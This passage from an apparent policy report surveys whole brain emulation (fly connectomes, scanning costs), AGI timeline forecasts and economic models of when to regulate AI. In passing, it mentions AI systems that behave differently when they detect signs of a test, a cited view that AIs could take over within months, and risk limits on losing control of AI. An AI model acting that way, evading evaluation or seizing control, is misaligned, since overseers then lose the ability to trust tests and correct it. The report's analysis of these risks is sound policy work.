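Every route described so far depends on finding a design or training method that works. *Whole brain emulation* would instead copy a brain, which already works. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to see how its nerve cells connect, use software to infer what each cell and connection does, and run the resulting model on a computer. A good enough copy of a capable adult's brain would be an AGI almost by definition.

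### The 2008 roadmap

The usual starting point is a plan by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. If *x*(*t*) is the state of a brain at one moment, *I* its input and *O* its output, then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to produce the same output as the brain, while an emulation also has to change its state by the same rule, *f*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event or report having no memory of it.

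Copying a brain does not require a theory of how brains produce thought, just as a scribe can copy a manuscript in a language he can't read. But the scribe has to know which marks on the page matter. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail that a copy might need:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, without any neurons |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
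| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and the state of their connections |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents inside each cell |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity |
| 8–9 | Also the structure and position of protein complexes |
| 10 | Single molecules |
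| 11 | Quantum effects |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that parts of an early emulation might need level 8 or 9. Emulation assumes that details below some level don't matter. This is true of computers, where a program gives the same answer whatever the exact currents in the chip. If brains are instead like turbulent water, which has no such level, emulation is infeasible. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the necessary level of detail an unresolved question.

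### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram, or *connectome*, of an adult fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million *synapses*, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. The project started from electron microscope images of brain slices 40 nanometres thick. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people, including volunteers from an online game, spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The map is incomplete. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but the project could attach fewer than half to a receiving neuron, because the thinnest branches often break off in the reconstruction. The map also lacks electrical synapses, which need sharper images.

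Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model at about level 4. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting value. When one neuron fires, it changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to by roughly

change in voltage = ± w · n

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two and the sign depends on whether the sender excites or inhibits. The constant *w* is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number that the team had to fit. Suppose *w* is 0.3 millivolts and a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. A connection of 10 synapses adds 3 millivolts, so three signals in quick succession make the neuron fire, while three widely spaced ones leak away.

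The team then tested the model on feeding. In the model, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and noted whether the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, began to fire. They did the same in real flies, using light to activate the neurons. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It missed four others. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no" would have scored 87%, because few types have any effect. The 10 out of 11 is more impressive than the overall accuracy, and so is the result of a control in which the team shuffled the strengths of the connections. Sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 shuffled runs.

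Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no input does nothing. This may be why the model missed the effect of one type of inhibitory neuron, which probably works by silencing another inhibitor. A second type that the model got wrong seems to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Because it has no resting activity, the model also has no sleeping or waking state, and Sandberg and Bostrom require roughly this kind of state for even a basic functional emulation.

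### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company said that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, is now Eon's head of engineering and also co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field. The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the announcement:

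| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain wiring | The FlyWire map |
| Strength of connections | Synapse counts and one constant, as in the 2024 model |
| Vision | A separate published model, which so far hardly affects behaviour |
| Body | A published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan |
| Walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links from brain to body | A few output neurons out of more than 1,000, with effects set by hand |
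| Hunger, hormones and learning | Largely missing |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory input to the brain model and reads the chosen output neurons. Those neurons can make the fly turn, speed up or start grooming, but the trained controllers move its legs.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that the walking proves little. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly body. After they trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might do the same, and Shiu concedes that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The feeding and grooming responses are better supported because they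 come from circuits that Shiu's team had tested against real animals. An obvious next test would be to shuffle the virtual fly's wiring and see whether it still finds its food.

Copying the brain alone may also not be enough. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, shows how that system interacts with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed that an emulation would need only the brain and some parts of the body.

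### What the wiring leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons can signal to which, but not how strongly, how fast or under what conditions. Suppose a neuron receives 20 synapses that excite it and 5 that inhibit it, all active at once. If every synapse is equally strong, the total is 20 − 5 = +15, and the neuron may fire. But Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. If each inhibitory synapse counts as ten, the same wiring gives 20 − 50 = −30, and the neuron stays silent.

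The strength of a synapse depends on its receptors and on how much signalling chemical it releases, and ordinary electron microscope images show very little of either. Other chemicals drift between cells that share no synapse. The worm is the best evidence that this matters. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of its 300 neurons. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took different paths from those expected from the wiring, because cells also communicate outside the synapses.

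Training can fill some of the gaps. In the vision model that Eon borrowed, researchers kept the known wiring of 64 cell types fixed and adjusted the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion in film clips. The trained network predicted how real neurons in the fly's visual system respond. This method works when scientists know what a circuit is for, but they can't define the task nearly as precisely for most of the human brain. Several sets of strengths may also perform a task equally well, so success does not prove that the model's strengths match those in the real brain.

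Brains also differ between individuals. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, a companion study to FlyWire, reports that strong connections are largely the same from fly to fly, but the exact number of synapses in a connection is surprisingly variable. This variation is less of an obstacle to AGI than it sounds, because a copy of any working human brain would do. But a copy that captured only what all brains share might have a newborn's abilities and would then need years of education to match a skilled adult.

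### From a fly to a mouse to a person

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published in *Nature* a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which is 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, nearly ten times as many synapses as the FlyWire map. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same region while the mouse was awake, so researchers can predict how a cell behaves from its wiring and check the prediction against the recordings. By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of the cells' long output fibres.

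| | Neurons | Volume to scan | Images at 10 nm | Share scanned at synapse level | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 0.002–0.006 mm³ (whole body) | 4–12 terabytes | all | about 150 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 80 terabytes | all | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 mm³ | 1 exabyte | 0.2% | 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | 2.4 zettabytes | under 0.0001% | hundreds |

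The largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, produced 1.4 petabytes of images. At that rate, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would produce about 1.7 zettabytes (1.7 billion terabytes). Storing this would cost about $34 billion, assuming $20 a terabyte. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would cut the cost to about $260 million, so storage alone need not prevent the project.

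Labour would be a major obstacle. If proofreading took as long per neuron as it did for FlyWire, a human brain would need about 20 million person-years. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for larval zebrafish, mostly because of better imaging and AI, but 86 billion neurons at $100 each would still cost $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fast microscopes that an American project is using for a 10 mm³ sample. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one in the same time would take roughly 100,000 of them. A newer method, *expansion microscopy*, swells the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Researchers can also use it to label proteins. It might reduce the cost and provide some of the missing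 chemical information, but nobody has yet used it to map the wiring of a whole mouse brain.

Running a copy of a brain looks easier than making one. Simulating a whole human brain in real time would take between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations a second, if a human neuron needs as much computing as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron. Fewer than 1,000 H100 chips could do this. Holding the brain's 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of data in memory would take at least 16,000 of them, but large data centres already have more. A Chinese team has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team based the connections on statistics from medical scans, so the simulation is the size of a human brain but not a copy of one.

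The table's last column may be the hardest to improve. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons in a living mouse only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Nobody expects to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn the rules that link structure to activity in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure nearly everything, and then apply those rules to larger brains. If mammals follow different rules, the plan will not work for mice or people.

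### Brain-like chips and algorithms

*Neuromorphic* chips imitate some of the brain's methods in hardware. Their artificial neurons stay idle until a signal arrives, and their memory sits close to the circuits that use it, which saves energy. Such chips might one day run an emulation using little energy, but they contain no information about any particular brain. Brain-inspired algorithms each borrow a single idea from the brain. Elastic weight consolidation, the method for reducing forgetting, is based on how brains seem to protect useful synapses. These are improvements to ordinary AI, and they could succeed even if emulation proves impossible.

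### A sound principle on a slow schedule

Copying the brain may, in principle, be the route most likely to work. Human brains already produce human intelligence, and no known law of physics forbids copying what they do, whereas nobody knows whether a larger language model can become an AGI. The fly results add some support, since a crude model with one fitted parameter predicted real behaviour.

The timing is much worse. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation had an advantage over AI because its goal was well defined, while AI had no clear measure of progress. They also warned that AI might overtake emulation, and so far AI has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. AI systems that do research could shorten the schedule a great deal if they also speed up neuroscience. But an AI that could compress decades of neuroscience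 into a few years would probably be close to AGI, and in that case AI research would reach AGI before emulation did.

### What a regulator could see

Copying the brain would give a regulator more warning than any other route, because the work has to pass through animals first. A convincing fly emulation should come before a mouse, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect a working mouse emulation to set off massive investment in a human one. That project would need buildings on the scale of chip factories, full of microscopes. Scanning also destroys the brain, so somebody has to donate one, which would bring in the authorities that oversee human tissue and medical research. Legislators can reasonably wait for the mouse before they write detailed duties, as long as someone monitors progress. Once a human emulation was finished, however, there would be little time to react, because it would occupy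 only a few petabytes and its owner could copy it as often as the available chips allowed. It would probably not trigger a compute threshold, because the original brain did the learning and the training compute might be close to zero. Running one copy for a year would use between 8 × 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but all of that is inference. A law that defined AI as a system trained on data could also fail to cover it.

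## Forecasts and models of when to regulate

Legislators who can't know which technical route will lead to AGI might rely instead on a forecast of when it will arrive. Published forecasts for something like AGI range from next year to the second half of this century, because forecasters are predicting different milestones and disagree about how fast AI research will go. Several economists take that uncertainty as given and ask what a regulator should do in the meantime.

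### Forecasts for the next few years

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that AI reaches this level by doing AI research.

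In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic did the most to change the group's mind. The report estimates that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their simulation had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

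They then used the same simulation to make a new forecast. It generates many possible futures, each with different values for the unknown quantities. They kept only the futures in which AI's speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026, and took the median arrival date among those. They also extrapolated several simpler trends:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
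| Straight-line trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up gained per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

Several of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The simulated date also depends on a small and unusual set of futures, which are the wrong ones to keep if the true speed-up is nearer 1.2. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

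METR's report mainly measures the present, and the forecasts based on it come from other people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article about AI that speeds up research. Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this change and also that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

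Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but he disputes the conclusions others have drawn from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is evidence only about AI research. A system that surpasses every AI researcher might still lack data about medicine or diplomacy, and somebody would have to collect it, only as fast as real-world events allow. This objection is strong against the forecast for 2028 but weaker against the forecast for AI research. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration, which METR's finding about *training* compute does not rule out.

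### What surveys of experts show

Surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

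Under the panel's demanding definition, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation in which AI falls short could delay the date by years. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. The survey did not tie the date to any technical route, so a respondent could expect larger models, brain emulation or a method not yet conceived.

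Small changes in wording can move survey forecasts of advanced AI by decades. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. Asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, they said 2116. Machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job, so the two answers, 69 years apart, are inconsistent.

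### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

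The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than two years later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 23% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2026, when it had already scored 53% a year earlier.

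One well-known forecast was too fast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI systems going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. They considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. OpenAI's revenue had slightly beaten the prediction, while scores on a coding benchmark had fallen well short. Both graders helped write the scenario. Their result also depends on how they average, since counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by subject, had already given a mean of 75% in February.

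The group's own dates have moved a lot since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added methods that did not rely on METR's time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation. Their favourite method extrapolates the extra speed that AI gives programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, doubling the extra speed from 0.5 to 1 makes them twice as fast as without AI. Three months later, METR's report made that forecast out of date too. Forecasters should change their minds in response to evidence, but a law built around any one of these dates would have needed revision within months.

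Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. A forecaster could therefore have been roughly right about jobs even if their predictions about mathematics were off by decades.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed an explanation for this pattern in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish the invention of a method from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Better models speed up invention, but hospitals, courts and factories largely set the pace of adoption. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around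 electric power.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they don't treat AGI as a moment when everything changes. Their view doesn't depend on a particular technical route to AGI, because slow adoption would delay the effects of any of them. They want governments to build resilience, for example through incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because it would create single points of failure.

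The argument is convincing for harms that spread with ordinary use, such as bad medical decisions by AI in hospitals, because regulators will usually have years to watch them develop. It is much less convincing for harms that need only a few users. A company can automate its own research without waiting for other institutions to change their procedures, and a small group of hackers can adopt a new model overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI as well. But this works only if power companies and hospitals adopt AI about as fast as attackers do, and their own theory is that large institutions adopt technology slowly.

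### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether to act or wait depends heavily on how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose, for example, that a new AI technology has an 80% chance of being safe. In full use, it brings benefits of 100 a year if it is safe and does net harm of 300 a year if it is dangerous. Once people depend on it, nobody can withdraw it. Full use is worth 20 a year on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), or 40 over two years, so it looks worth allowing.

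But suppose the truth comes out after one year. A regulator could then allow nothing in the first year and full use in the second if the technology is safe, which is worth 80. The extra 40 is *option value*, what a decision-maker gains by delaying a costly decision until more is known. If people learn only by using the technology, a year without it teaches nothing, and a small trial does much better:

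| Plan | Value if time reveals the danger | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 40 | 40 |
| 10% use for a year, then decide | 76 | 76 |
| No use for a year, then decide | 80 | 20 |

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied learning by waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many industries choose between an old technology and a new one that makes productivity grow faster but may bring a disaster at an unknown date. Each quiet year makes society more confident that no disaster is coming. If the initial chance that the technology is dangerous is *p*, and a dangerous one causes disasters at rate *λ*, then after *t* quiet years the chance has fallen to

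p · e^(−λt) / (p · e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

With *p* at 30% and *λ* at 20% a year (invented numbers again), it falls to about 14% after five years and 5% after ten. A disaster harms the industries that have adopted the technology, and some of them can't switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because society has more to lose in a disaster. Companies that ignore part of the damage adopt too quickly, and a uniform tax on all industries generally does not fix this because their risks differ. The model's main limitation is its assumption that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. In reality, five years without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety if hardly anyone had used the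 technology.

In a 2025 paper, Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption, that regulators learn about AI's harms from actual use. He finds that faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for fast adoption is stronger if people can reverse it. In the invented example, if a regulator could switch the technology off after a year, immediate full use would be worth 100, more than any plan in the table. Whether people can reverse the adoption of AI depends on how a company releases it. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Gans's argument also fails for a harm so severe that society can't learn from its first occurrence.

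*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, presents a model in which developers can learn from a limited release before they serve everyone. Developers choose how novel to make their systems, and more novel systems have less predictable side effects. Requiring approval or testing is not enough, because developers still have too little reason to avoid risky designs. If tests are cheap, combining required testing with liability for harm comes close to the best outcome, even when a developer can't pay for all the damage. The result depends on tests that reveal the harm, which is hard to assume for AI systems that behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

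### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale a technology, and it can't later reduce the scale. The company and the regulator both learn as time passes and as the technology grows, and the company always knows at least as much as the regulator. The company is also bolder, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an unusually large share of the gains.

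The regulator first works out the path it would choose if it ran the company itself. If *ℓ_t* is the scale in period *t*, it maximises the expected value of

V(μ₁, ℓ₁) + β · V(μ₂, ℓ₂) + β² · V(μ₃, ℓ₃) + …

Here *V* is the benefit to society, *μ* is the current belief about whether the technology is good or dangerous, and *β*, a number below 1, gives later periods less weight. The best scale for each period becomes a cap. The company may operate at any scale up to the cap, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. In the table above, the cap for the first year would be zero if the danger becomes known with time alone and 10% if it becomes known only through use.

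Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however bold it is. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets the path the regulator wanted. If it stops below the cap, it has either learned something bad or wants to keep the option of stopping later, and a company that bold slows down only when society would gain too. If the number of possible scales is finite, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to abandon. Other policies can lose credibility. For example, a company that expects a regulator to give in may change its behaviour to influence the next rule.

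The cap also works if delay gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe, for example through safety research or new institutions, so the result does not depend on learning alone.

The model's weakest assumption is that the regulator can measure how far the technology has scaled and stop it at the cap. Training compute may be a reasonable measure for larger training runs, but it would miss most of the progress in a system that improves its own software or keeps learning after release. The theorem also covers only companies that are more willing to take risks than society is. A company that was too cautious, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, could stay below the cap and deprive people of a useful technology.

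### Races between companies

Modeling a single company facing a regulator is a simplification, since each lab also worries about the others. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two companies that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Progress raises a company's profit and lowers its rival's. It also creates a risk of a disaster that ends all profits, which depends only on how advanced the leading technology is.

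Suppose both companies have reached stage *t*. If *π* is a company's profit and *λ* is the disaster risk, a company that expected its rival to stop now would continue as long as

(proportional gain in π from a little more progress) > λ(t)

If another month of progress adds 3% to a company's profit and carries a 1% risk, the company continues. If the risk has risen to 4%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each company sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the percentage gain in profit equals the risk, because one can stop there knowing that the other will follow. Competing companies still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and usually further.

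This protection can fail if companies take too long to detect that a rival has stopped. They may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. If detection is fast enough, they all stop eventually, and under a further technical condition the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay. When each company strongly suspects that the other would never stop, every outcome is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse at first, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

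These results favour setting up inspections before anyone wants to stop. But the model makes coordination easier than it would be in practice. In the model, there are only two companies, they know exactly how the risk grows, and all the danger comes from building the technology. A real lab could stop training and still face serious risks from an AI system already in use.

### Whether extra time buys safety

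Slowing AI development helps less if safety research achieves little in the extra months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who makes two promises before knowing how productive that research will be. The first is to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI, for which the AI Futures Project has proposed a limit of 1% per company. The second is to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a rival has little chance to catch up.

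In Gan's main scenario, the last stage of development takes 18 months at full speed and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Without protection, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Even with all computing devoted to safety, that would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can bring the risk down to the permitted level within 30 months.

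Gan looks most closely at a policy of putting all computing into safety first and catching up later. Because computing doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late can reproduce its original research programme with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If all the rest goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% figure is based on safety research that is only just productive enough for the policy to work, so better research would lower it further. Customers lose the whole value of the service for the first two years, which amounts to 13% of its value over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed in the scenario, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough, and customers would lose only about 4%.

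These percentages illustrate how the parts of the model interact, but they aren't measurements. Gan takes the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Enforcing the ceiling would also require assessing that risk every month. The most useful result for lawmakers is that better evidence about safety research reduces the sacrifice needed for a given level of protection, which is a reason to collect that evidence before setting a strict limit.

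### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty about the route to AGI and its date can affect a legislator's choice. Suppose that any rule costs 10, and that a rule averts harm of 100 if it fits the route that leads to AGI. Nobody knows that route today, and a rule written now has a 60% chance of fitting it. Acting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

A legislator who waits learns the route, but with probability *q* the rule then comes too late and achieves nothing, so waiting is worth 90(1 − *q*). The legislator can also *prepare* by spending 5 now on expert staff and reporting duties, to help the government notice the danger sooner and act faster. If this halves *q*, preparing is worth 90(1 − *q*/2) − 5, or 85 − 45*q*.

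Waiting is better than acting now if *q* is below 0.44, but preparing is better than both if *q* is between 0.11 and 0.78. Below 0.11, delay is so safe that preparation wastes money. Above 0.78, even a prepared government would probably be late, so acting now is better, with its 60% chance of the right rule.

The forecasts matter because they affect *q*. Suppose that the route became clear today, that passing a law takes two years, and that the harm, if it hasn't already begun, has the same chance of beginning each month. If the harm has an even chance of coming within *m* years, then *q* = 1 − 2^(−2/*m*). If *m* is one year, which is close to the AI Futures Project's view, *q* is 0.75. If *m* is 24 years, based on the expert panel's median of 2050, *q* is 0.06. Preparing is narrowly the best choice in the first case (51, against 50 for acting now) and only slightly worse than waiting in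 the second (82 against 85). A legislator who gave each forecast equal weight would put *q* at about 0.40, which would make preparing worth 67, waiting 54 and acting now 50. She can therefore choose to prepare without deciding which forecasters are right.

This conclusion depends on how well preparation works. If the new staff and reports reduced *q* by only a tenth, preparing would never be the best choice. An agency that doesn't read the reports it collects, or can't hire people who understand the technology, might reduce *q* by no more than that.

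A law that is easy to amend makes early action more attractive. Suppose that legislators who chose the wrong rule can correct it at a loss of 5, and that the correction comes in time as often as a rule made after waiting would. Acting now is then worth 88 − 38*q*, which is better than preparing at every value of *q* and better than waiting unless *q* is below 0.04. This advantage depends on legislators actually correcting bad rules. At a *q* of 0.3, an amendable law is worth 77, but if they corrected a bad rule only half the time, it would be worth 63, less than the 72 from preparing. The example also leaves out the burden on businesses of planning around rules that may change.

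A rule that fits every route avoids the need to guess. If one averted the full 100, it would be worth 90 today, and nobody would have a reason to wait. A broad rule will usually do less than one designed for the actual danger, so suppose that it averts 70 and still costs 10. That is worth 60 now. If legislators can later spend another 10 on a specific rule that averts the remaining 30, the combination is worth 80 − 20*q*:

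| Choice | q = 0.06 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait | 85 | 63 | 45 | 23 |
| Prepare | 82 | 72 | 63 | 51 |
| Specific rule now, easily amended | 86 | 77 | 69 | 60 |
| Broad rule now, specific rule later | 79 | 74 | 70 | 65 |

The broad rule becomes the best of the five once *q* passes 0.44, because most of its value doesn't depend on perfect timing. Liability for harm, whistleblower protection and a duty to report serious incidents come closest to this rule because they can apply to a brain emulation as easily as to a language model. A compute threshold is too narrow, because several of the routes could lead to AGI without crossing it. However, liability and incident reports work mostly after something has gone wrong. If the harm were irreparable, the broad rule might avert much less than 70, and if it averted less than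 60, it would be worth less on its own than the specific rule written today.

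## The European Union's AI Act: early law, later revision

The European Union is the clearest case of legislating early. The European Commission, its executive, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal regulated uses of AI, banning a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and setting detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no rules for models without a particular purpose.

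This was a sensible design for the AI of 2021. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that regulators developed their tools for systems that do one job. Someone inspecting a program that ranks job applicants knows what goes in, what should come out and which groups it might treat unfairly, and a second inspector can repeat the test. A general-purpose model can rank applicants, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and debug software. Those uses raise different problems, and no single test covers them all.

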